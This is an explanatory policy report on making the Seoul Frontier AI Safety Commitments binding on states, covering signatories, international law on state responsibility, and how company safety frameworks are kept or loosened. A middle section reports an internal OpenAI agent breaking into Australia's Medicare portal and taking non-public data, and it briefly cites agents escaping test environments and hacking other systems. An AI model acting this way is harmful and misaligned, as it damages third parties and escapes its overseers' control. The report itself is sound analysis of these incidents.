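# Turning Company Pledges on Frontier AI Safety into Obligations of States

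## What did AI companies promise at Seoul, and why does the promise not fit a UN text?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle the most dangerous abilities of their models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations signed at the start, and four more had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to assess their models for severe risks, to decide in advance how much risk would be too much and, as a last resort, not to build or release a model. The commitments give no one the power to enforce them.

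The United Nations looks like a natural place to make the Seoul commitments firmer, since frontier models cross borders and nearly every country is a member. But the UN is an organisation of states, and its texts mostly ask or oblige states to act, not the companies that the Seoul commitments address. Anyone who wants to carry the commitments into a UN text has to choose a new addressee (the person or body that a text asks or obliges to act) and work out what that addressee could sensibly promise.

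### Frontier AI and safety frameworks

The signatories define frontier AI in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy published by AGORA) as general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. "General-purpose" means that the same model can, for example, write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop counting as frontier AI without changing, once better ones come out. A frontier developer is a company or other body that builds frontier AI.

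A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses severe risks, what limits it sets and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September, according to METR's comparison of these documents, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, last updated December 2025).

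Most frameworks tie safety measures to thresholds for what a model can do. The developer first identifies ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, most commonly by helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks or automating AI research. For each of these, it sets the threshold by describing an ability that would make the danger real. It tests its models for these abilities, usually before release and often during training as well. It also writes down beforehand what has to happen once a model reaches a threshold: tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), restrictions on what users can get out of the model, or a halt.

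In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then commits not to deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The "Critical" level covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

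Other companies set their thresholds differently. Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of its listed threat scenarios, while xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores. Cohere's framework focuses more on harms in particular fields of use, such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination, than on catastrophe. The companies all promised to set thresholds, but each chose its own, so there is no common threshold that a UN text could copy.

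### The eight commitments

In the short Seoul text, the signatories promise to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. Eight numbered commitments follow, grouped under three "outcomes".

Outcome 1 is about identifying, assessing and managing risk, and it takes up five of the eight:

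- Commitment I is to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Commitment II is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how the company chose them, to give specific examples, and to monitor how close a model is to a breach. The signatories add that it should be possible to assess whether a breach has happened.
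- Commitment III is to explain how the company will find and apply the measures that keep risks within those thresholds.
- Commitment IV is to lay down what happens if a model reaches a threshold. The company may carry on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. In the extreme it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to do all of this, and to take account of emerging international standards.

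Outcome 2, on accountability, contains only commitment VI, in which the companies promise to adhere to the first five commitments and to assign people and resources to that work. Outcome 3, on transparency, contains two. The companies promise in commitment VII to be open to the public about how they carry out the other commitments, and in commitment VIII to explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks and the framework. The signatories also affirm a looser list of good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protection against insider threats, and tools that let users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

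Commitments VII and VIII leave companies a good deal of discretion. Under commitment VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The company itself weighs that balance. Under commitment VIII, it must explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

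The largest freedom comes before the numbered commitments begin. Because the science is young, the companies' approaches "may evolve", and when they do, the company will publish an update with its reasons. On a natural reading, a developer can loosen a threshold and stay within the text as long as it explains itself in public. Revision is routine in practice. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. A UN text that incorporated company frameworks by reference would be tying itself to documents that can change several times between two sessions of the General Assembly. (Whether companies have kept their word is another matter; by METR's count in December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework.)

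### What the text already asks of governments

No government is a party to the Seoul commitments. Britain and South Korea only announced them, but governments have a part in four of the eight. Under commitment I, a company assessing risk should consider the results of outside evaluations, which may include those of its "home government", the Seoul text's term for the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. Under commitment II, the company should set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government. Under commitment VII, it should share details that it cannot publish with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that the government appoints. Commitment VIII mentions governments as possible participants in the whole process.

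Commitment II also says that thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party", which is probably the most useful clause in the document for anyone drafting at the UN. If the United States and China joined an agreement limiting how much help a model may give with biological weapons, the American and Chinese companies that signed at Seoul would already have said, in 2024, that their thresholds should match it. "Should" is a weak word, and the other roles for home governments are qualified by "as appropriate". Still, the companies accepted in principle that states might agree on limits and that company limits would then follow.

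The headquarters test usefully gives each company exactly one home government, though a company may train and sell its models far from its head office.

### Who signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original sixteen companies. The official list, in the government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one change since then, an update on 7 February 2025 that added organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. In December 2025, METR still counted sixteen original signatories and four later ones.

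| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | 11 |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | none | 1 |
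| France | Mistral AI | none | 1 |
| **All** | **16** | **4** | **20** |

That makes six home states. The UN has 193 members, so 187 of them have no signatory at all.

This count of signatories only roughly matches the number of frontier developers. Nvidia signed, but it mainly designs chips. Some developers are also missing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, observed in January 2025 that most Chinese companies were conspicuously absent. MiniMax and 01.ai joined a few weeks later, but DeepSeek, whose free model had just caused Nvidia's share price to fall, did not. Adding the missing developers would make China's row considerably longer but would probably not add many other countries. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the power to slow AI development lies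 with a few companies and "the few governments that host them".

Five of the twenty companies that signed are based in China or the United Arab Emirates, neither of which joined the separate statement that governments adopted at the summit. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted that statement, including those of Canada, France, South Korea and the United States. The Australian government hosts the text as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

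In September 2026, six American companies, all Seoul signatories, joined a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump described as "morally binding" but which came with no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). As with the Seoul commitments, companies made these pledges and no state answers for them.

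Some people who welcomed the Seoul commitments when they were announced already saw them as a first step. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in the UK government's announcement that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

### Whom a UN text can bind

If a UN text copied commitment IV and changed only the subject, each state would promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. Most of the 187 would be making a promise about models they do not have. For the six home states, the promise would apply to the wrong party, since the models are generally trained by companies rather than governments. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, comes nearest to an exception.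 Keeping "companies" as the subject would not work either, because of the limits on what UN instruments can do.

A treaty is the firmest of these texts. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form" and governed by international law. A later convention, *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), covers agreements to which international organisations are parties. Neither provides for a company as a party. Governments sign contracts with companies, and courts enforce them, but the International Court of Justice held in 1952, in a dispute between Britain and Iran over an oil concession, that such a contract was not a treaty. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, normally by ratifying it, and applies to companies when those states pass laws to carry it out.

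A General Assembly resolution is much easier to get but much weaker. Every member has one vote and may propose a text at any time, as Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker. The United States and China have each sponsored a resolution on AI. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the budget, so a state or company that ignores one breaks no law. Resolutions can still affect the law indirectly. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that they can sometimes be evidence that a customary rule, binding on states generally, exists or is emerging, though this takes wide support and usually a long time.

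Only the Security Council can bind every UN member without asking for each one's consent, because members agree under Article 25 of the Charter to accept and carry out its decisions. It has used this power to make states regulate private conduct. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it required all states to adopt laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. At times the Council addresses private actors directly, with demands on armed groups or sanctions against named companies, though the sanctions take effect because states freeze the money. Even the UN's strongest instrument therefore works on companies mainly through governments, and it is also the hardest to obtain. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Three of those five countries are home to fifteen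 of the twenty Seoul signatories.

### UN texts that speak to companies anyway

The UN does sometimes address companies. The best-known example is its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states, endorsed in June 2011. Principle 1 begins "States must protect against human rights abuse" by third parties, including businesses. Principle 11 is "Business enterprises should respect human rights." The text uses "must" for states because human rights law already binds them, and "should" for companies.

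The commentary describes the companies' responsibility as a global standard of expected conduct that applies wherever they operate, whether or not their governments do their part. But it leaves liability and enforcement largely to national law, and the introduction says the principles should not be read as "creating new international law obligations". *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, the UN human rights office's guide to the principles for companies (BankTrack's copy), also says the principles are not in themselves legally binding, though it calls them the standard of practice now expected of all governments and businesses.

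This precedent shows that a UN body can endorse a text with duties for states in one chapter and expectations of companies in the next, but it applies to frontier AI less well than it first appears to. Under Principle 12, companies should respect at least the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work. States spent decades agreeing on those lists before anyone asked companies to follow them. No such list exists for frontier AI, so a principle that "developers should respect the thresholds" would refer back to whatever each developer had written.

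The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* of 2024 is closer in subject but looser in form. All 193 member states adopted it as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. It contains "objectives, principles, commitments and actions we undertake", where "we" means the states, and it covers only the non-military domain. In places the states also call on technology companies to act, for instance to respect human rights, but this is only a request, and the companies promised nothing in return. The Compact has the political weight of a General Assembly resolution.

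Outside the UN, governments and companies have gone further and signed the same document. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée, as host, published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is dated 9 November 2026 and lists the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. The declaration deals with the addressee problem by giving some promises to developers and some to policy makers, and making others joint. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut models down. Policy makers commit to offer whistleblowers secure channels.

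The Paris Call has few signatories and no binding force. The Dutch government names nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026) counted six states and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, a day after the meeting. On either count, Canada and France are the only signatory states that are home to companies that signed at Seoul. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

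A UN text on the Seoul promises, then, could speak to companies, but it could bind only states, and it would need a verb that makes sense for a state. There are three candidates:

- **Recognition** is a UN act that endorses, notes or registers the companies' pledges without obliging any state to enforce them.
- **Reporting** has each state submit a national report, which is a regular statement to an international body about the developers under its jurisdiction and its rules for them.
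- **A host-state duty** obliges the host state, meaning the state made answerable for a developer, to require that developer to adopt a safety framework and follow it.

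## Does international law already make states answerable for the AI developers they host?

International law already makes states partly answerable for the AI developers they host. A state is generally not responsible for what a private AI company does, but it can be responsible for failing to take reasonable steps against serious harm that it should have foreseen. A UN text obliging host states to require safety frameworks would therefore build on an existing duty. That duty is vague about what a government has to do about AI, though, and states disagree about how far it applies to computer intrusions. Often no court could hear a claim that a state had breached it.

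### When a company's act counts as the state's

Attribution means treating someone's conduct as the conduct of a state. The International Law Commission, a UN expert body that codifies and develops international law, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly apply them, and most lawyers regard the main rules on attribution as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

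A state answers for its own organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, even when officials exceed their instructions. It does not normally answer for a private company. Licensing or taxing the company makes no difference. According to the Commission's commentary, even owning it is not enough without some further link between the state and the conduct. Three exceptions matter most for AI developers:

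- Under Article 5, a company's conduct counts as the state's when the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that role. The commentary gives the example of private security firms that guard prisons. A developer whose model decided visa applications under such a law could fall under the same rule.
- Under Article 8, conduct counts as the state's when the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high bar for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Washington had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the Court did not attribute their abuses to it, because it had no effective control over the operations in which they committed them. By the same reasoning, a large defence contract would not make everything a developer does an act of the government.
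- Under Article 11, a state answers for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran did this after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going.

The Commission wrote these rules with people in mind, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing websites and running code) may do things nobody told it to do. A court would probably look at who was running the agent. If it was a company, the state's responsibility depends on the company's relationship to the state. If it was a ministry, the state would probably be responsible even for actions beyond the agent's instructions, as it is for officials who exceed theirs, but no international court has decided this.

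### The duty of due diligence

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to stop activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming others. A state that fails to take those measures is responsible for its own omission, so a claimant does not have to attribute the company's act to the state.

The duty is usually traced to a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide fumes drifted across the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible and set detailed rules for the smelter, including emission limits that varied with the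 weather.

The Corfu Channel case of 1949 made a state's knowledge central to its responsibility. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but reasoned that Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about them. Every state, the Court said, has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. The Court also said that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge, though it may make a court more willing to infer it from circumstantial evidence.

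The Pulp Mills case, decided in 2010, arose after Uruguay authorised foreign companies to build mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and to be vigilant in enforcing them, against private operators as well as public ones. It added that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, but it left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform Argentina in advance, but it rejected the pollution claim because Argentina could not prove that the mill had caused the damage it alleged.

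In 2001, the International Law Commission adopted a second set of articles, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under these articles, states should require prior authorisation, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states likely to be affected. The definition of risk seems well suited to frontier AI because it includes a low probability of disastrous harm. The scope seems a poor fit, however, because the articles cover only activities that could cause harm through their "physical consequences". A chemical plant easily qualifies. An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen might arguably qualify, but a model that copies files from a foreign server probably does not.

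Together, these authorities require a claimant to show that the state knew or should have known of the risk, that serious harm was foreseeable, that the state had the capacity to act, and that it failed to take the measures a reasonable government in its position would have taken. This is an obligation of conduct, meaning a duty to make a proper effort rather than to achieve a given result. A state that regulated sensibly and enforced its rules is therefore not in breach merely because a company still caused harm.

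In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. The principle that governments must sometimes legislate to control private actors is therefore well established for environmental harm, but less so for harm done using computers. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by computer, but they made this a voluntary norm. The Netherlands regards due diligence online as binding law, but the British government concluded in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule.

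### The argument from precaution and the right to life

A more ambitious argument starts from the possibility of human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an international legal obligation to regulate AI development. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI may threaten human extinction. Scientists do not agree on the probability, but they generally accept that it is above zero.
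2. Under the precautionary principle, where harm may be irreversible, states should not postpone preventive measures because the science is uncertain.
3. This is a general principle of international law, so it applies without a treaty on AI, and it has expanded from the environment to cover any existential risk to humanity.
4. The right to life requires states to take positive steps to protect people, as well as not to kill them.
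5. Precaution governs how states carry out that duty. A threat to everyone's life therefore calls for regulation now, before anyone can establish how likely it is.

The fourth step is well supported. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private persons and companies. The argument also avoids the problem of "physical consequences", because a human rights claim does not depend on how the harm reaches people.

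The third step is much weaker because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle remain debated. Its best-known formulation, in the non-binding 1992 Rio Declaration, is about environmental damage. In a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef, the United States argued that precaution was an "approach" and not a rule of customary law, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to settle the question. The International Court of Justice accepted in Pulp Mills that precaution might help to interpret a treaty, but held that it did not shift the burden of proof. In a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor mining companies, the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a "trend" towards customary status. The International Court of Justice went somewhat further in its climate opinion, treating precaution as one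 of the factors in judging due diligence.

On this record, precaution probably affects how much care a court would expect when a risk is uncertain. A free-standing duty to regulate any technology that might end humanity would go considerably further, and no international court has recognized one.

The reach of human rights duties is also disputed. The UN treaty on civil and political rights requires each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads those words as excluding people abroad. The Human Rights Committee disagrees, and says that states should also deal with companies based on their territory whose activities directly and foreseeably affect the right to life elsewhere. Courts have been cautious about extending duties to people abroad. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected climate change claims by young people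 in Portugal against 32 other states because the claimants were not within those states' jurisdiction. China has signed the UN treaty but not ratified it, and the United Arab Emirates is not a party.

This objection weakens the extinction argument less than it first appears to. If a model killed everyone, the dead would include the host state's own residents, whose lives it plainly has a duty to protect. For a resident of the United States or France, the argument therefore doesn't depend on whether that duty extends to people abroad. That question matters far more for lesser disasters that mainly harm foreigners, such as an attack on another country's hospitals.

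Even a court that accepted all five steps would have to decide what to order. Precaution is a reason not to wait, but it is compatible with a licensing system, mandatory testing, a ban on certain training runs or a well-funded research institute. A government could also say that it had already acted. By early June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to submit powerful models voluntarily for government cybersecurity testing before release, according to an article summarised on the website of Australian MP Kate Chaney, *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026). Many people would say that a voluntary scheme is not a reasonable response to a small chance of extinction, but neither precaution nor the right to life specifies which measures a state must take.

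Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has taken a similar position, with less legal argument. In September 2026 he sent an open letter to countries and AI developers, as AFP reported in Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). The UN's news service, in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), quotes Türk as calling self-regulation by frontier companies "nowhere near sufficient". The few states that host those companies, he wrote, "have a particular obligation" to require responsible conduct and to hold the companies accountable. He asked host states to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to require human rights due diligence (a company's own process for finding and reducing its effects on people's rights, separate from the state's duty of the same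 name). A week earlier, he had called on the countries that host AI development to agree on international red lines, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported.

A letter from the High Commissioner cannot create law, and a "particular obligation" of host states is not a settled category in any treaty. The general idea behind it is orthodox, however. Türk's office had published a report on states' duties in June. According to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office considers that the duty to protect human rights requires states to regulate private actors throughout the AI supply chain, including developers. This applies the first of the UN's Guiding Principles. Türk adds some concrete measures and the claim that hosting a frontier developer makes the duty heavier.

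Türk published the letter on 14 September. That day, staff at an Australian government agency were checking an email from OpenAI about an incident of the kind Türk wanted companies to report.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

The fullest account comes from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health body, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

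OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard of it a week after that.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Security Council met that day to discuss the risks of frontier AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 July.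 The tabled documents and Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026) date it to June. It was still 18 June in the United States when the intrusion happened, so "July" looks like a slip.

The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". It later apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

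Nothing in these accounts suggests that the American government instructed or controlled the agent, or adopted its conduct afterwards. The agent's conduct therefore cannot be attributed to the United States, and Australia would have to argue that the United States had neglected its own duty.

Knowledge would be the hardest element to prove. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time, and there is no public evidence that the US government did. Australia would have to argue that the United States should have known, by June, that developers were running agents with internet access and weak safeguards, and that such agents might break into foreign systems. The executive order on cybersecurity testing supports that argument a little because it shows the government was already worried about what models could do to computers. But the clearest warnings came afterwards. In July, a swarm of OpenAI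 agents escaped their testing environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face. By 4 August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said that their models had hacked real organisations during safety testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The United States would find it much harder to call the same intrusion unforeseeable if it happened in December 2026.

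The harm also looks too small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. Australia had to close the portal and move the data, which is a real burden but far less serious than ruined crops or dead sailors. Australia could argue that breaking into a government server violates sovereignty whatever the agent takes, a view that some states hold and others reject. It could also point to what a similar agent might do to a hospital system. That foreseeable danger would strengthen a demand for better rules, but compensation would still depend on the damage done.

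Capacity is the easiest element to establish, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and the United States can legislate for it. The intrusion took about an hour, which was too short for any government to intervene, so the question is what rules should have been in place beforehand.

Reasonable rules might have required developers to restrict internet access for agents without normal safeguards, monitor what those agents did, and tell the government promptly about any intrusion. Testing before public release, which the executive order requested, would not necessarily have helped, because this agent was internal. A reporting rule would have made the most obvious difference. If OpenAI had been required to inform the US government within a few days of documenting the breach, the United States would have known in August and could have warned the Australian government roughly four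 weeks before the company did. If the United States had then failed to pass on the warning, its silence would have looked rather like Albania's silence about the mines.

As things stood, Australia would probably have lost on both knowledge and harm, and it does not seem to have made a claim. The inquiry Albanese announced was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Compensation from the company would be a separate matter. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability systems built around national borders deal poorly with AI harm that crosses them.

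The case also shows that governments have an incentive not to require incident reports, because a government that learns less about its developers can more easily say that it did not know. The "should have known" test limits this excuse only where a court is willing to find that a reasonable government would have asked.

### What a new text would add

A new text could name the measures. At present, lawyers have to argue from fumes, mines and river water to what a reasonable government would require of an AI company. A text could say that a host state must require a published safety framework, or prompt reports of intrusions, and a government would then have much less room to claim that a voluntary scheme was enough. (How to word such a duty, and how reports should pass between states, are questions of their own.)

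A new international obligation could also set a date by which states must pass a law. A state usually breaches a duty to prevent harm only when the harm occurs, though it can breach procedural duties earlier, as Uruguay did. That is a poor fit for catastrophic risk, which states need to act on before any harm occurs. With a fixed date, anyone could check which states had passed the law on time, without having to prove damage or causation.

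Finding a forum is also difficult, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Among the six home states of the Seoul signatories, only Canada has a general acceptance in force, with reservations. A treaty could give the Court jurisdiction over disputes about AI developers, or set up a regular meeting at which states question each other's performance. The meeting would be weaker but easier to agree on.

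Even a non-binding General Assembly resolution could help, because courts look at widely accepted standards when they decide what due diligence requires. If most states, including those that host AI developers, had endorsed prompt incident reporting, the next government in Australia's position could cite that as evidence of what a reasonable host does.

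## What would UN recognition of the pledges add, given how far they have been kept?

A UN resolution that simply welcomed the Seoul commitments would probably add very little. At the end of 2025, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework. Most of the frameworks are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has followed them, and at least three companies have loosened theirs. Recognition would be worth more if it came with a public register that companies had to qualify for and could be removed from. Judging by earlier UN schemes, though, such a register would do more to make companies publish documents than to change how they behave.

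### Who has published a framework

The signatories promised to publish their frameworks before the French summit of February 2025. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and twelve again that December, so the companies that missed the deadline did not catch up during the year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories with no framework. It separately lists IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices.

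| Home state | Signatories | Had published by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.ai, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 (Naver) | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 (G42) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 (Cohere) | none |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |
| **All** | **20** | **12** | **8** |

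France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, and its only signatory missed it.

METR's December 2025 count appears to be the most recent full one, and the true figure for late 2026 may be higher. Chinese companies have started to adopt safety measures. Around the beginning of December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risk, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-owned Global Times. DeepSeek never signed at Seoul, so its policy does not raise the count. MiniMax, which did sign, held back some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version after tests in which the model broke published cryptographic schemes and found ways to attack the company's own infrastructure. This is roughly what the Seoul commitments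 call for, although METR had listed MiniMax a year earlier as having no framework.

A published framework may also leave out central parts of the Seoul text. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain all three. On a strict reading of commitments II and IV, six of the twenty companies had written the core of the promise into a framework by December 2025, and Anthropic has since removed part of it.

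### How much the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has made the most detailed assessment of the twelve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance (who takes the decisions and who checks them). A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, and 100% if it covered the practice in exemplary detail. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

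Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, and many of its criteria, such as having an executive risk officer, go well beyond the Seoul text. The median therefore does not show that the typical company has kept 18% of its Seoul promises. The scoring also takes judgment, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

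The comparison between companies is more useful for anyone drafting a UN text. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best available provisions would earn 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy. In risk analysis, even the best provisions would earn only 39%, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well. If Stelling and colleagues are right, a UN text could reasonably require a lot on governance now but would have to give companies more latitude in how they measure risk.

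Vagueness does the most damage in thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what would count. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" instead and drops the example. An outsider with good data could have argued that research had doubled in speed, but would find it much harder to argue that an unspecified acceleration had become substantial.

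Some thresholds also depend on what other companies do. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, a model that is only as dangerous as a rival's might never reach the threshold. Even when a threshold is clear, a company's leaders may be free to accept the remaining risk, as OpenAI's framework allows. The company can then reach its own threshold, release the model and still be following its framework. This falls short of commitment II, under which a breach should be recognisable.

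### What companies have taken out

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that both had become weaker in places. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the final version, published that August, it removed the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal councils that review its decisions, and added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model on the ground that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

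Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It published its reasons at length. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear justification for their changes.

The Seoul text allows any revision that a company explains in public. Oddly, this means Anthropic could drop a central promise and still comply, while two companies that made smaller changes without giving clear reasons arguably did not. A UN body that recognised the commitments as they stand would also recognise that rule.

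### Whether companies follow what they wrote

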